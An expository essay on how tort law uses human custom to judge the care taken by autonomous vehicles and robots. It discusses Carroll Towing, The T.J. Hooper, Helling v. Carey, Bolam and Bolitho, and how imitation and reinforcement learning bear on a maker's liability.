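# Customary human practice as the standard for judging autonomous robots and vehicles

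## Negligence, custom and how robots learn from people

When a machine injures someone, courts and regulators often judge it by comparing it with people. A driverless car or surgical robot could be held to what most drivers or surgeons do, what careful ones do, or what written rules require, and these standards can conflict. The choice of standard matters for all embodied agents, meaning machines that sense and act in the physical world without step-by-step human control. Choosing has become harder as developers have moved from machines that copy human behaviour to machines that search for behaviour that works better.

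If a truck pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the road in front of a driverless car, the car could brake, as most human drivers would, though some of them would still hit the truck. It could also steer through the remaining gap, or drift, deliberately sliding its tyres to move sideways through a space too tight for ordinary steering. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of such a junction, varying the car's speed, the time left before impact and the grip of the road. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and cut the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, against 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. But the researchers assumed that the car's sensors detect obstacles and road lines, so the simulations are weak evidence about swerves for obstacles that are not there. They list such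 needless swerves as a hazard because they may cause a rear-end collision or a loss of control, and they also warn that a late swerve may bring the car into oncoming traffic.

Rally drivers drift to get out of trouble, as Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) point out in *Race to Recovery*, but ordinary drivers do not. The stability systems in production cars are designed to prevent skids and offer little help once the driver has lost control. Suppose the car drifts, misses the truck and hits a cyclist, or it brakes, as nearly anyone would, and its passenger is badly hurt. In either case the victim may sue, and the argument will depend partly on what human drivers do.

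### Negligence and three senses of "normal"

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules in computer logic, quotes the classic English definition from *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856). Under that definition, a person can be negligent by omitting what a reasonable person would do, or by doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not do. The passenger's complaint is about an omission, and the cyclist's is about an action.

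The standard of care is the level of care the law requires, and conduct that falls below it is a breach. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, the claimant must prove not only that the defendant was negligent but also that the claimant suffered harm and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

People often call conduct "normal" without saying which of three things they mean. One is custom, which is what most people or firms in an activity do, whether or not it is careful or lawful. Another is what careful people do. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, stresses that the law's reasonable person is not the average person, since the average person may sometimes text while driving and the reasonable person would not. The third is what specific legal rules, such as speed limits, require. On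 a foggy road with a limit of 25 miles per hour, most drivers might go 35 and a careful driver might go 15.

Each of these has a different effect in court. NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, a New Mexico jury instruction for negligence claims against product suppliers, treats customary practice as evidence of ordinary care, but adds that the standard of care fixes what ought to be done "whether it is usually complied with or not". Breaking a specific rule counts against a defendant more than obeying it helps, since obeying the law does not prove that a person took care. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors who find that someone broke a safety law, and that the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, must find negligence unless the violation was excused. The law must also be meant to prevent that kind of harm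 and to protect people like the victim. So if the car in the example crossed a solid centre line to miss the truck, a Californian court would probably want to hear an excuse, however sensible the manoeuvre looked.

Custom influences juries more than its formal status as "evidence" suggests. Abraham (2001) argues in *The Trouble With Negligence* that "reasonable care under the circumstances" is so general that jurors in most cases must create a norm for the case in front of them, and that two juries could reach opposite verdicts on identical facts without either being open to correction. A custom is specific enough that jurors don't have to create a norm. If tugboats customarily carry satellite navigation, the jury need only decide whether this tugboat carried it. Custom has even more force in medicine, where it sets the standard of care itself, as H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*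 explains.

### The Carroll Towing test

Where custom does not settle the matter, American judges and scholars often compare costs and risks. The best-known statement of this approach comes from the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was lying at a Manhattan pier. After two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly, six barges broke loose together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had left 21 hours before she broke away.

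The question was whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions and found no general rule, because the danger varies with the place and the time. The owner's duty, he wrote, depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. A person who omits a precaution is liable when

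*B* < *P* × *L*

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm to be expected without it. Hand offered the algebra as a way to make the idea clearer, and put no figures into it. In a crowded wartime harbour, during working hours, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

To apply the test to the car with invented figures, suppose that evasive steering adds $150 to the cost of each car, and that over a car's life there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that steering would avoid and braking would not. If such a crash causes a loss of $400,000, then *P* × *L* is $400, which exceeds the $150 burden, so the test appears to require the feature. But if there is also a 1 in 5,000 chance that a needless swerve causes an equally bad crash, the burden rises by $80 to $230, and the maker should still fit the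 feature. If a needless swerve is as likely to cause a crash as steering is to prevent one, the burden is $550 and the test no longer requires the feature. For an untested manoeuvre, usually nobody knows the chance that a needless swerve will cause a crash.

The test did not displace custom. Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and thought that if the harbour's custom was not to stay, this might be a situation "where custom should control". Yet the earlier cases he reviewed included an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for breaking loose with nobody on board, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour.

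### Four situations

An agent may follow custom or depart from it, and the injured person may complain that it did too little or that it tried something untested. The combinations raise different problems:

| | Complaint: it did too little | Complaint: it tried something untested |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent follows custom** | The car brakes in a straight line, as drivers do, and hits the truck. The passenger argues that it should have steered. | The car edges into a junction to make others give way, as drivers do, and causes a crash. The claimant argues that nobody had checked whether the habit is safe for a machine. |
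| **The agent departs from custom** | The car does not slow down beside a parked school bus, as most drivers would, and hits a child. | The car drifts around the truck and hits a cyclist. |

The maker of the car that only brakes can point to custom, but custom has not been a complete defense since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without radios. As evasive steering becomes cheaper and better tested, *B* falls, and the passenger's case improves even if human drivers don't change their habits.

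Edging into a junction is a less familiar problem. The custom is real, but it developed among people who can read each other's faces and gestures. Its safety record comes from human drivers, so a maker that relies on it is using evidence about a different kind of driver. The car that fails to slow beside the school bus is in the worst position of the four, because custom and the cost-benefit test are both likely to count against it, unless the maker can show that some other precaution did the same job.

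Scholars have seen the greatest unfairness in the case of the drifting car. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts that use custom as a benchmark tax innovators and subsidise those who copy conventional technology. In their hypothetical case, a doctor invents a way to stabilise accident victims that injures 2% of them, while the customary method injures 5%. Among 1,000 patients, the new method would spare 30 people. But Parchomovsky and Stein think it quite possible that doctors who keep to the old method would defeat every claim, while those who adopt the new one would pay damages for all 20 injuries they caused. This outcome depends on how much weight courts give to custom. Parchomovsky and Stein describe a presumption of negligence against a defendant who departs from a safety custom, which is much stronger than the New Mexico instruction, where custom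 is one piece of evidence among others.

Some suspicion of novelty is still reasonable. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Abraham discusses, a man built a chimney through his haystack to keep it from overheating. According to the report of the case, the stack caught fire "in spite, or perhaps in consequence of this precaution", and the flames reached his neighbour's property. An untested safety measure can cause an accident, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether it did.

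### Before and after harm, maker and machine

Unlike liability, which is judged after harm has occurred and concerns one event, certification comes before use. A regulator decides whether a type of machine may operate at all, and has to consider the whole range of situations it will meet. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, 2025). A fleet could meet that benchmark over millions of miles and still drive carelessly on one occasion. Official approval also does not necessarily end a later lawsuit. Under the New Mexico instruction, compliance with government standards, like compliance with custom, is evidence of care but not conclusive.

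*Mind the Gaps* suggests comparing the vehicle's behaviour with what one would expect of a human driver in the same task. But a car has no legal duties, and a claimant has to sue a person or a firm. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, reports broad agreement among legal scholars that automation will move claims away from driver negligence and toward manufacturers' product liability. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Under one of the two tests that American courts use for design defects, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design existed and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. This is a cost-benefit analysis much like Hand's, but applied to a design rather than to a decision on the road.

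Judging the maker instead of the driver also changes which custom is relevant. The New Mexico instruction refers to what is customary in "the supplier's business", so the comparison would be with other manufacturers, not other motorists. A car that only brakes may follow the custom of drivers but fall behind that of an industry that has begun to fit evasive steering. Conversely, a firm may have tested its software as thoroughly as any competitor, and its car may still do something that no careful driver would do.

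### From copying people to pursuing a reward

Imitation learning is a common method that trains a system to reproduce the actions people took in recorded situations. For a car, engineers record the sensor readings and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals at each moment. A program then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings until its output for each recorded situation is close to the driver's action. The resulting system tends to drive as the people in the recordings did, including their bad habits. It learns little about emergencies that seldom appear in the recordings.

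In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical score, called a reward, rather than from a model answer. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. This repeats until the score stops improving. Developers often have a system learn to drive passably from people first, then improve it through reinforcement learning. Some add a human reference policy, a model of how people act in each situation, to keep the second stage from changing the system's behavior too much from what it learned in the first.

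A reward need not refer to human practice, and even a very simple one can produce unusual behaviour. Ilie and colleagues describe an earlier controller for a 1:8-scale racing car that was rewarded for progress around the track and penalised for leaving it. The controller began to drift because drifting was the fastest way round. Their own system learned to race in simulation, then learned to recover from skids when rewarded for regaining control quickly. Across 294 simulated loss-of-control states, it recovered nearly three times as often as a standard path-following controller. On a 1:10-scale car, it recovered half the time from a state in which the standard controller failed on every attempt. These results show that developers can now train the manoeuvre in the opening example, but not that a full-size car should drift on a public road, because the tests covered only control, without traffic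 or the need to detect it.

Other projects differ in how much they rely on copying or searching. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a collision-avoidance system that learned from a physics-informed reward instead of reference trajectories. The paper justifies evasive manoeuvres at the limits of tyre grip on the grounds that braking alone is often insufficient. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a method that started from imperfect demonstrations. Ilie and colleagues report that it did better than either pure copying or pure reinforcement learning.

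How a system learned affects the legal defence its maker can offer. If the system imitates people, the maker can at least argue that the car did what drivers do, and the dispute is then about whether that custom was careful. If the system found its own solution, there may be no custom to cite, and jurors would again have to create a norm for a manoeuvre that none of them has ever performed. A human driver facing the truck has perhaps a second to react, whereas the maker chose the reward long before, including how heavily to penalise a collision, a lane departure or a needless swerve, and probably has simulation results for each. Those records could supply the estimates of *P* and *L* that Hand's court never had. The passenger could use them to show that the maker knew braking would often fail, and the cyclist could use them to show that the maker knew what a drift might hit.

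## Tugs without radios: when following industry custom is no excuse

The maker of a car that only brakes can argue that every other maker's car does the same. American courts usually answer this defence with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 Second Circuit decision about two tugboats without working radios. Judge Learned Hand, who later devised the Carroll Towing test, held the tugs liable and wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. According to Go Syfert's page *The Tj Hooper*, 89 different courts have cited the opinion. The facts of the case support a narrower rule than courts usually take from it.

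### The gale of March 1928

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, and headed north, each towing three barges loaded with coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, at about midnight on the 8th in fair weather. By noon the next day they were off Atlantic City in an easterly gale. It blew at 40 to 50 miles an hour for five hours or more. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, the pumps failed, and both barges sank on 10 March after their crews got off.

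Four other tugs, each also towing three loaded barges, had set out the same afternoon and sheltered behind the breakwater. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, heard evidence from three of their captains. All three had picked up radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds, though two said that seeing other tugs head in had also influenced them. At ten that evening, about two hours before the *Hooper* passed the breakwater, another broadcast warned of winds "fresh to strong".

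The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received none of these forecasts. Their owner had supplied no radios, and each captain had brought his own. The *Hooper*'s set was practically useless before she left port, and the *Montrose*'s was home-made and worked badly. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts, and the captain of the *Hooper* said he quite likely would have. Coxe found no other fault in how the tugs made the voyage, because neither the barometer nor the sky had given a clear warning in time. The claim against them therefore depended on whether the owner had a duty to provide working radios, which no statute required on tugs of this kind.

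Coxe decided that the owner had such a duty, and Hand's court agreed. Both courts also found the barges unfit for an ordinary March gale. The tug owner therefore owed only half the barges' value, and the tugs and barges were jointly liable for the coal.

### How many tugs had radios

The two courts reached the same result from different findings about custom. Coxe relied on the captain of one of the sheltering tugs, who said that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe concluded that the use of radio amounted "almost to a universal practice", so an owner had to supply a working set. On this view, the tugs lost because they fell short of the custom of their trade.

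Many of the radios belonged to the captains, and Hand based his opinion instead on how many owners had equipped their tugs with them. "One line alone did it", he wrote, while the others relied on their crews, if they relied on anyone. Both findings could be true, since most tugs may have had a radio aboard although few owners had paid for one. The 90% figure is also uncertain, because it was one captain's estimate, and Coxe's opinion is inconsistent about whether that captain's own radio belonged to him or to his company.

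Neither finding describes a trade that had settled on doing without radios. On Coxe's finding, the tugs departed from custom, and a court needs no new principle to hold that against them. Hand found "no custom at all", and he thought that in such a case the court could say that the owners who had bought the device were right and the others "too slack". In his famous passage, he went further than either finding required. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that some precautions are so imperative that even universal disregard will not excuse leaving them out.

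The remark in *The T.J. Hooper* that custom is not a complete defence is a dictum, meaning that the decision did not need it and later courts are free to ignore it. Courts have mostly adopted it anyway, and some accounts have changed the facts to fit it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) says the industry's custom was not to have radios, which neither court found. Because so many courts have adopted the remark, the case is good authority that custom is not a complete defence, though it is a poor example of a court condemning what everyone in a trade did.

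### From an "unbending test" to a piece of evidence

Hand admitted that some courts, including his own, had treated the general practice of a trade as the measure of care. Pennsylvania's highest court had stated that view most bluntly in *Titus v. Bradford etc. R* (1890). A narrow-gauge railroad carried standard-gauge car bodies on its own trucks, and where the bearings did not fit, its workers packed them with hardwood blocks and telegraph wire. After a brakeman died, Judge Mitchell overturned a judgment against the railroad because witnesses on both sides agreed that narrow-gauge lines regularly carried cars this way.

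Mitchell thought that even proof of danger would not have made the practice negligent. He took "reasonably safe" to mean safe by the habits and ordinary risks of the business, and he treated ordinary usage as the "unbending test" of negligence. He worried that without this test, juries would set the rules. They may judge individuals, he argued, but they must not "dictate the customs or control the business of the community". He also thought that the brakeman, after five or six months on these trains, had accepted the risk.

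The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in another case about a brakeman. In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor ordered the brakeman, Behymer, onto the icy roofs of some freight cars to release the brakes. The engine picked up the cars and stopped suddenly, and the jerk threw him off balance. His trousers caught on a nail and he fell between the cars. The railroad argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes (1903) disagreed in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, writing that "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

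Holmes accepted that some bumping and jerking was to be expected when freight trains stopped. But the railroad's employees knew that the roofs were icy and that a man was standing on one, and a jury could find that they therefore had a duty to stop gently. The usual way of stopping had developed under more ordinary conditions. A robot that copies what people usually do is open to the same criticism whenever its situation differs from the ones in which the habit developed.

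The modern American position is close to Holmes's. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Its Section 13 treats compliance with custom as evidence that conduct was not negligent, but allows a court or jury to find negligence anyway. Custom can be strong evidence. Judge Fuchsberg (1982) explained in *Trimarco v. Klein* that it reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn the safe way. But customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so a jury must still be satisfied that the custom is reasonable.

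In that case, Vincent Trimarco, a New York tenant, was sliding open his glass bathtub door in July 1976 when it shattered and cut him severely. It was ordinary glass, which looks the same as safety glass. The landlord's managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords who installed shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. That custom covered new and replacement doors, but this door was old and had never broken. Fuchsberg held that the jury could decide whether cheap, readily available safety glass and the growing custom of using it had made a once acceptable door unreasonable. The court still ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to older doors.

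Courts now also weigh actual practice against written recommendations. In July 2011 a foul ball fractured the skull of Spencer Ludman, a high school baseball player standing in an opening of the visitors' dugout. His expert cited a voluntary standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials that called for fencing across the whole opening of a sunken dugout. The home school wanted to show the jury nine other dugouts in its conference, seven of which had two unfenced openings at the front like its own. The trial judge excluded this evidence, comparing it to a speeding driver's excuse that the whole line of cars was speeding.

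Wiggins (2017), writing for the Iowa Supreme Court in *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*, rejected the comparison with speeding because speed limits are mandatory and no statute specified how the school had to build a dugout. The jury at the new trial was to hear evidence of both the standard and the custom, and neither would be conclusive. But Iowa courts don't admit every habit as custom. Wiggins cited a case in which a company's practice of dumping spoiled molasses wherever was convenient showed only that it took no precautions. In another, the design criteria for public highway bridges were no evidence of custom for bridges on private roads, because the traffic was so different. The argument that a driverless car edged into a junction as human drivers do would meet a similar objection.

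### Epstein's defence of custom

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who wrote a history of the subject in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), defends custom more generally in *Intuition, Custom, and Protocol* (2006), a lecture on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that customs grow out of many trial-and-error decisions, and that practices that work badly tend to die out. A custom's survival is therefore a rough sign that it is useful. This process may not select the best rule, but it should eliminate the worst.

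Epstein also argues that outsiders may not understand how a trade works, and that the people in it may be unable to explain their own conventions. A judge who hears a poor explanation of a practice therefore can't infer that the practice is poor. Epstein concludes that if traders have a standard way of doing business, it would be most unwise for an outsider to decree that another way would serve them better.

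Epstein's examples are mostly commercial terms and property rights. To extend the argument to safety, one must also assume that the people at risk take part in the bargain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radio costs a tug owner $100 a year and saves the barge owner $300 a year in expected losses. The barge owner would pay $200 more a year for a tug with a radio, and both would gain. If hardly any tugs carried radios, a court might infer that the radios were worth less than they cost. That inference is reasonable when the parties deal with each other often and understand the risk.

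*The T.J. Hooper* was largely a dispute between parties linked by contract. The barge owner sued under its towing contract, and the cargo owners had contracts with the barge owner. Hand thus announced his rule in the setting where Epstein's argument is strongest. Even there, a barge owner could not easily have known whether a captain's home-made radio worked. Trimarco had a contract too, but he could not see what kind of glass was in the apartment he rented. H2O notes that one side may know less about a risk than the other and so be unable to bargain for the right precaution. A passenger in a driverless taxi, who cannot inspect its software, is in much the same position.

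The argument loses its main support when the people at risk are strangers. Cyclists do not negotiate with the companies whose cars they meet on the road, so an industry could adopt a custom that benefits the companies and their customers but leaves cyclists with the injuries. Bederman (2012) argues in *Torts* that custom usually counts for less in tort than in other fields of law because injurer and victim do not share a community. Epstein himself warns that a contract's harm to outsiders can far exceed the gain to those who made it. Courts may still use custom as evidence of what is feasible, but it no longer shows that the people at risk would have accepted the trade-off.

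Epstein also concedes that custom works badly when conditions change suddenly. His example is the fur trade in Quebec, where demand for beaver pelts rose sharply and the old rule that whoever caught an animal kept it led to overhunting. Gradual adjustment was too slow, so the tribes had to switch to a system of hunting territories. A trade faced with a new technology may be in a similar position, since its customs developed before the technology existed.

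Someone who accepts all this may still prefer custom to the judgement of courts, because judges and jurors already know the outcome and have seldom run a tug or designed a robot. Abraham compares a jury that must create its own norm to a legislature that requires air bags in cars, except that the jury's norm applies to only one case. Mitchell raised an early form of the same objection when he feared that juries would run the railroads.

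Hindsight was less of a problem in *The T.J. Hooper* than it might have been, because the court knew what four tug captains had decided without knowing that a gale was coming. Hand noted that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts, "confirmed by their own conduct at the time". He also discounted part of the *Hooper* captain's testimony because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning". But even the evening forecast scarcely foretold a gale of that strength, and the court still had to guess, after the barges had sunk, what the two captains would have done if they had heard it.

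The worry about expertise is weaker when someone in the trade has already adopted the precaution, because the court then has to choose between two existing practices rather than invent one. The judgement of insiders is also not always best. Epstein describes a rule for emergency doctors, developed by feeding hundreds of cases into a computer, that sorted patients with chest pain using only three questions. It identified heart attacks with 95% accuracy, compared with 75 to 89% for experienced doctors, and sent fewer healthy patients for special treatment. Neither custom nor a judge's intuition would have produced that rule. The evidence for it came from testing, and a maker of robots can usually supply far more such evidence than a towing company could.

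### When courts demand more than custom

The decisions that require more than custom have several facts in common. The precaution was cheap. Hand noted that an adequate receiver cost little, and Fuchsberg mentioned the modest cost of safety glass. The precaution was also already on the market. Hand wrote of "new and available devices", and his reasoning does not oblige anyone to invent one. The receiver was "reasonably reliable if kept up", but nobody had kept up the captains' own sets.

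The danger was serious because tugs with heavy barges strung out for half a mile could not manoeuvre easily in bad weather, and radio gave their captains warnings of dangers "of which they can learn in no other way". In Behymer's case the precaution was only a gentler stop, but everyone involved knew about the ice. Hand later built most of these considerations into the Carroll Towing test.

In each of the leading cases, someone had already taken the precaution. One towing line had bought radios, and New York landlords had been fitting safety glass for years. Under Hand's words about universal disregard, a court could find negligence even if no one had taken the precaution, but courts have reason to be more careful then. In a 1996 boat-building case that Go Syfert lists, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, said that a court needs good reason to find that a whole trade has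 lagged.

Evasive steering in cars only partly meets these conditions. A radio adds almost no danger, since a mistaken forecast keeps a tug in harbour for a night, and safety glass is no more dangerous than the glass it replaces. A needless swerve can kill someone, so a court would need evidence of how the feature performs in traffic before treating it as Hand treated radios.

### What an early AI standard can prove

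AI developers often hope that an industry standard will settle what care requires. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, usually in writing. It differs from custom because a committee can publish one before anybody follows it. The International Organization for Standardization has issued standards for managing AI systems and their risks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued a risk management framework. These documents have not been through the trial and error that gives custom its authority in Epstein's argument. Hurwitz and Lu say that a standard in a new industry may reflect convenience or necessity more than tested expert judgement.

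Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases on technology and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat non-compliance as enough by itself. The number of cases was fairly small, but the pattern agrees with section 13. They expect courts to use early AI standards mainly as evidence on particular points. An expert may cite a standard to support an opinion about reasonable testing, and a claimant may use one to show that a precaution was feasible or that developers knew of a danger before the accident. The standard must also apply to the defendant and address the risk at issue. A firm that follows a standard for managing AI projects, for example, has shown something about its organisation but very little about whether its car should have swerved.

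*Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, shows how little an industry standard can help a defendant. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's classification of driving automation, to show that its system was at level 2 and required the driver's constant supervision. The judge refused the claimants' request to exclude the standard as prejudicial, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in 2025. Such a classification can help show who was supposed to watch the road, but not whether the design or the warnings did enough to make drivers watch it.

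Mandatory rules have more force against a defendant than voluntary standards do. Under the New Mexico instructions that NMOneSource publishes, following an industry custom does not excuse breaking a government requirement. A maker that ignored a voluntary AI standard could still show, as the school in Iowa did, that most of its competitors ignored it too. The claimant's best answer would be to point to a competitor that had followed the standard at reasonable cost, like the one towing line that bought radios.

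## The glaucoma test: when following medical custom is an excuse

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed custom, a defence that *The T.J. Hooper* denied to tug owners. Professional custom, meaning the accepted practice of a skilled profession, was itself the standard of care. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002) explains that jurors in an ordinary negligence case must weigh safety against the cost of precautions, whereas jurors in a malpractice case decided only whether the doctor had complied with custom, because the profession had already done the weighing.

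*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) traces this privilege to the beliefs that lay jurors are not competent to condemn a method doctors widely follow, and that doctors put their patients' interests before their own income. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, Arizona's highest court relied on the second belief to explain why doctors may set their own standard and automotive engineers may not.

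Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, describes the privilege as a presumption that a patient could overcome if medical experts testified that the customary practice was itself faulty, or if the carelessness was plain to anyone. For example, surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient could not always escape liability by proving that surgeons customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges.

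### Helling v. Carey

Neither exception seemed to apply in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), but the Supreme Court of Washington still held two eye doctors negligent for doing what their whole specialty did. Barbara Helling first consulted them in 1959 for short-sightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she came back repeatedly with irritation, which they blamed on the lenses. Dr Thomas Carey first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, at about her eleventh visit. She had open-angle glaucoma, in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, usually without early symptoms. She was 32 and had already lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

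Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40. Carey put the rate of glaucoma in that group at 1 in 25,000 or less, compared with 2 to 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on damages only. Justice Hunter reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, that it required no judgement, and that early detection would have let doctors halt the disease. The one patient in 25,000, he wrote, was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. He quoted Hand's remark that some precautions are so imperative that even universal disregard is no excuse for omitting them. Hand had cited a towing line that had bought radios, but Hunter named no eye doctor who routinely tested younger patients.

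Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, and that this came close to strict liability, or liability without fault.

The state legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer reports that the statute was meant to nullify *Helling*. It did not fully succeed, because in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the same court held that the *Helling* rule had survived. The court noted that the legislature had written of the skill that doctors possess, not the care that they practise.

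Peizer also complained that nobody could tell what *Helling* required. It could be read narrowly, as obliging eye doctors to test every patient for glaucoma, or broadly, as obliging all doctors to run every cheap, safe and reliable test for a serious disease. He listed dozens of candidates, from blood counts to electrocardiograms. He compared the decision to a rule that Holmes laid down in 1927 for drivers at railway crossings, who had to stop, look and listen, and perhaps get out of the car. Seven years later Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be futile or even dangerous, and warned judges against setting rules of conduct that were not based on experience.

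### Counting the false alarms

Hunter did not work through the Carroll Towing test, and his opinion gives no price for the pressure test. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the pressure test costs $10 and blindness is a $500,000 loss. At a risk of 1 in 25,000, the expected harm is $20 per patient. That is twice the cost of the pressure test, so the doctors should have given it.

This calculation assumes that the test is always right. Peizer, citing eye specialists, reports that raised pressure does not always mean glaucoma, that normal pressure does not rule it out, and that the instrument can scratch the cornea. Utter himself acknowledged that a high reading calls for further tests. In an illustrative table in Risinger's *Whose Fault?*, a lecture on error rates in forensic science, pressure screening misses half of all glaucoma cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of people without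 the disease. At those rates, testing 25,000 young patients would produce about 1,250 false alarms and have an even chance of finding the one real case. If each false alarm costs $300 in further visits and tests, the false alarms add $15 per patient tested.

| What the sum includes | Burden per patient | Expected harm avoided per patient | Does the Carroll Towing test require screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
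| The test alone, assumed never to err | $10 | $20 | Yes |
| The test and the follow-up of false alarms | $25 | $20 | No |
| The same, with half of all cases missed | $25 | $10 | No |

The result depends heavily on the value placed on sight. If its loss is valued at more than $1.25 million, the test becomes required even on the least favourable line of the table. But the table leaves out some drawbacks of testing. Doctors would have to repeat the test, because a single one would not protect a patient for twenty years. Treatment can also do harm. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.3*, a casebook supplement, quotes a finding that treating raised pressure and early glaucoma causes eye irritation and increases the risk of cataracts.

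Medical research has not supported Hunter's confidence in the test. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, reported that only about one in ten people with raised pressure has glaucoma, and that pressure screening is justified only alongside a test of the visual field. The proportion would be far lower among people under 40. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (2013), a panel that reviews the evidence for screening, could not determine whether glaucoma screening does adults more good than harm.

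Hunter reasoned from a patient he knew to be ill, whereas an eye doctor in the 1960s saw thousands of young patients and could not tell which one had glaucoma. But Helling was short-sighted, and glaucoma is more common in short-sighted people, according to an earlier report by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (1996), so her risk was probably higher than 1 in 25,000. The court could have made a narrower and safer ruling about short-sighted patients who keep returning with eye trouble.

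### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts still defer to medical custom more than the *Helling* court did. In 1954 John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, received electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and staff did not hold him down. He dislocated both hips and fractured his pelvis. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants, which prevented fractures but carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

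Forty years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had two episodes of serious breathing difficulty, and the doctor the nurses called did not come. His heart then stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted she should have come, but she testified that even if she had, she would not have put a tube into his airway, the one step that could have saved him. Five experts said a competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three said it was reasonable not to.

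Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge need not accept a body of expert opinion merely because its members are distinguished. The experts must have compared the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion that withstands logical analysis. In one of his examples, solicitors in Hong Kong customarily handed over a buyer's money relying on the other solicitor's promise. When one of those solicitors absconded, the court found the custom negligent because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected that judges would rarely reject the opinion of competent medical experts, and the boy's family lost the case.

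Helling would probably have lost in England under either decision. Her doctors followed the universal practice of their specialty, and that practice had a logical basis because the risk was much lower for younger patients than for older ones. Under *Bolitho*, judges must examine how the experts reasoned about risk, whereas Hunter replaced the experts' conclusion with his own.

### The American retreat

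Many courts in the United States have moved away from deferring to medical custom by asking juries what a reasonable doctor would have done, rather than what doctors usually do. Peters's survey of state law, published in 2000, found that eleven states and the District of Columbia had expressly refused to equate custom with reasonable care. Another nine states had adopted the reasonable-doctor test without discussing custom. Together they made up about 40% of American jurisdictions.

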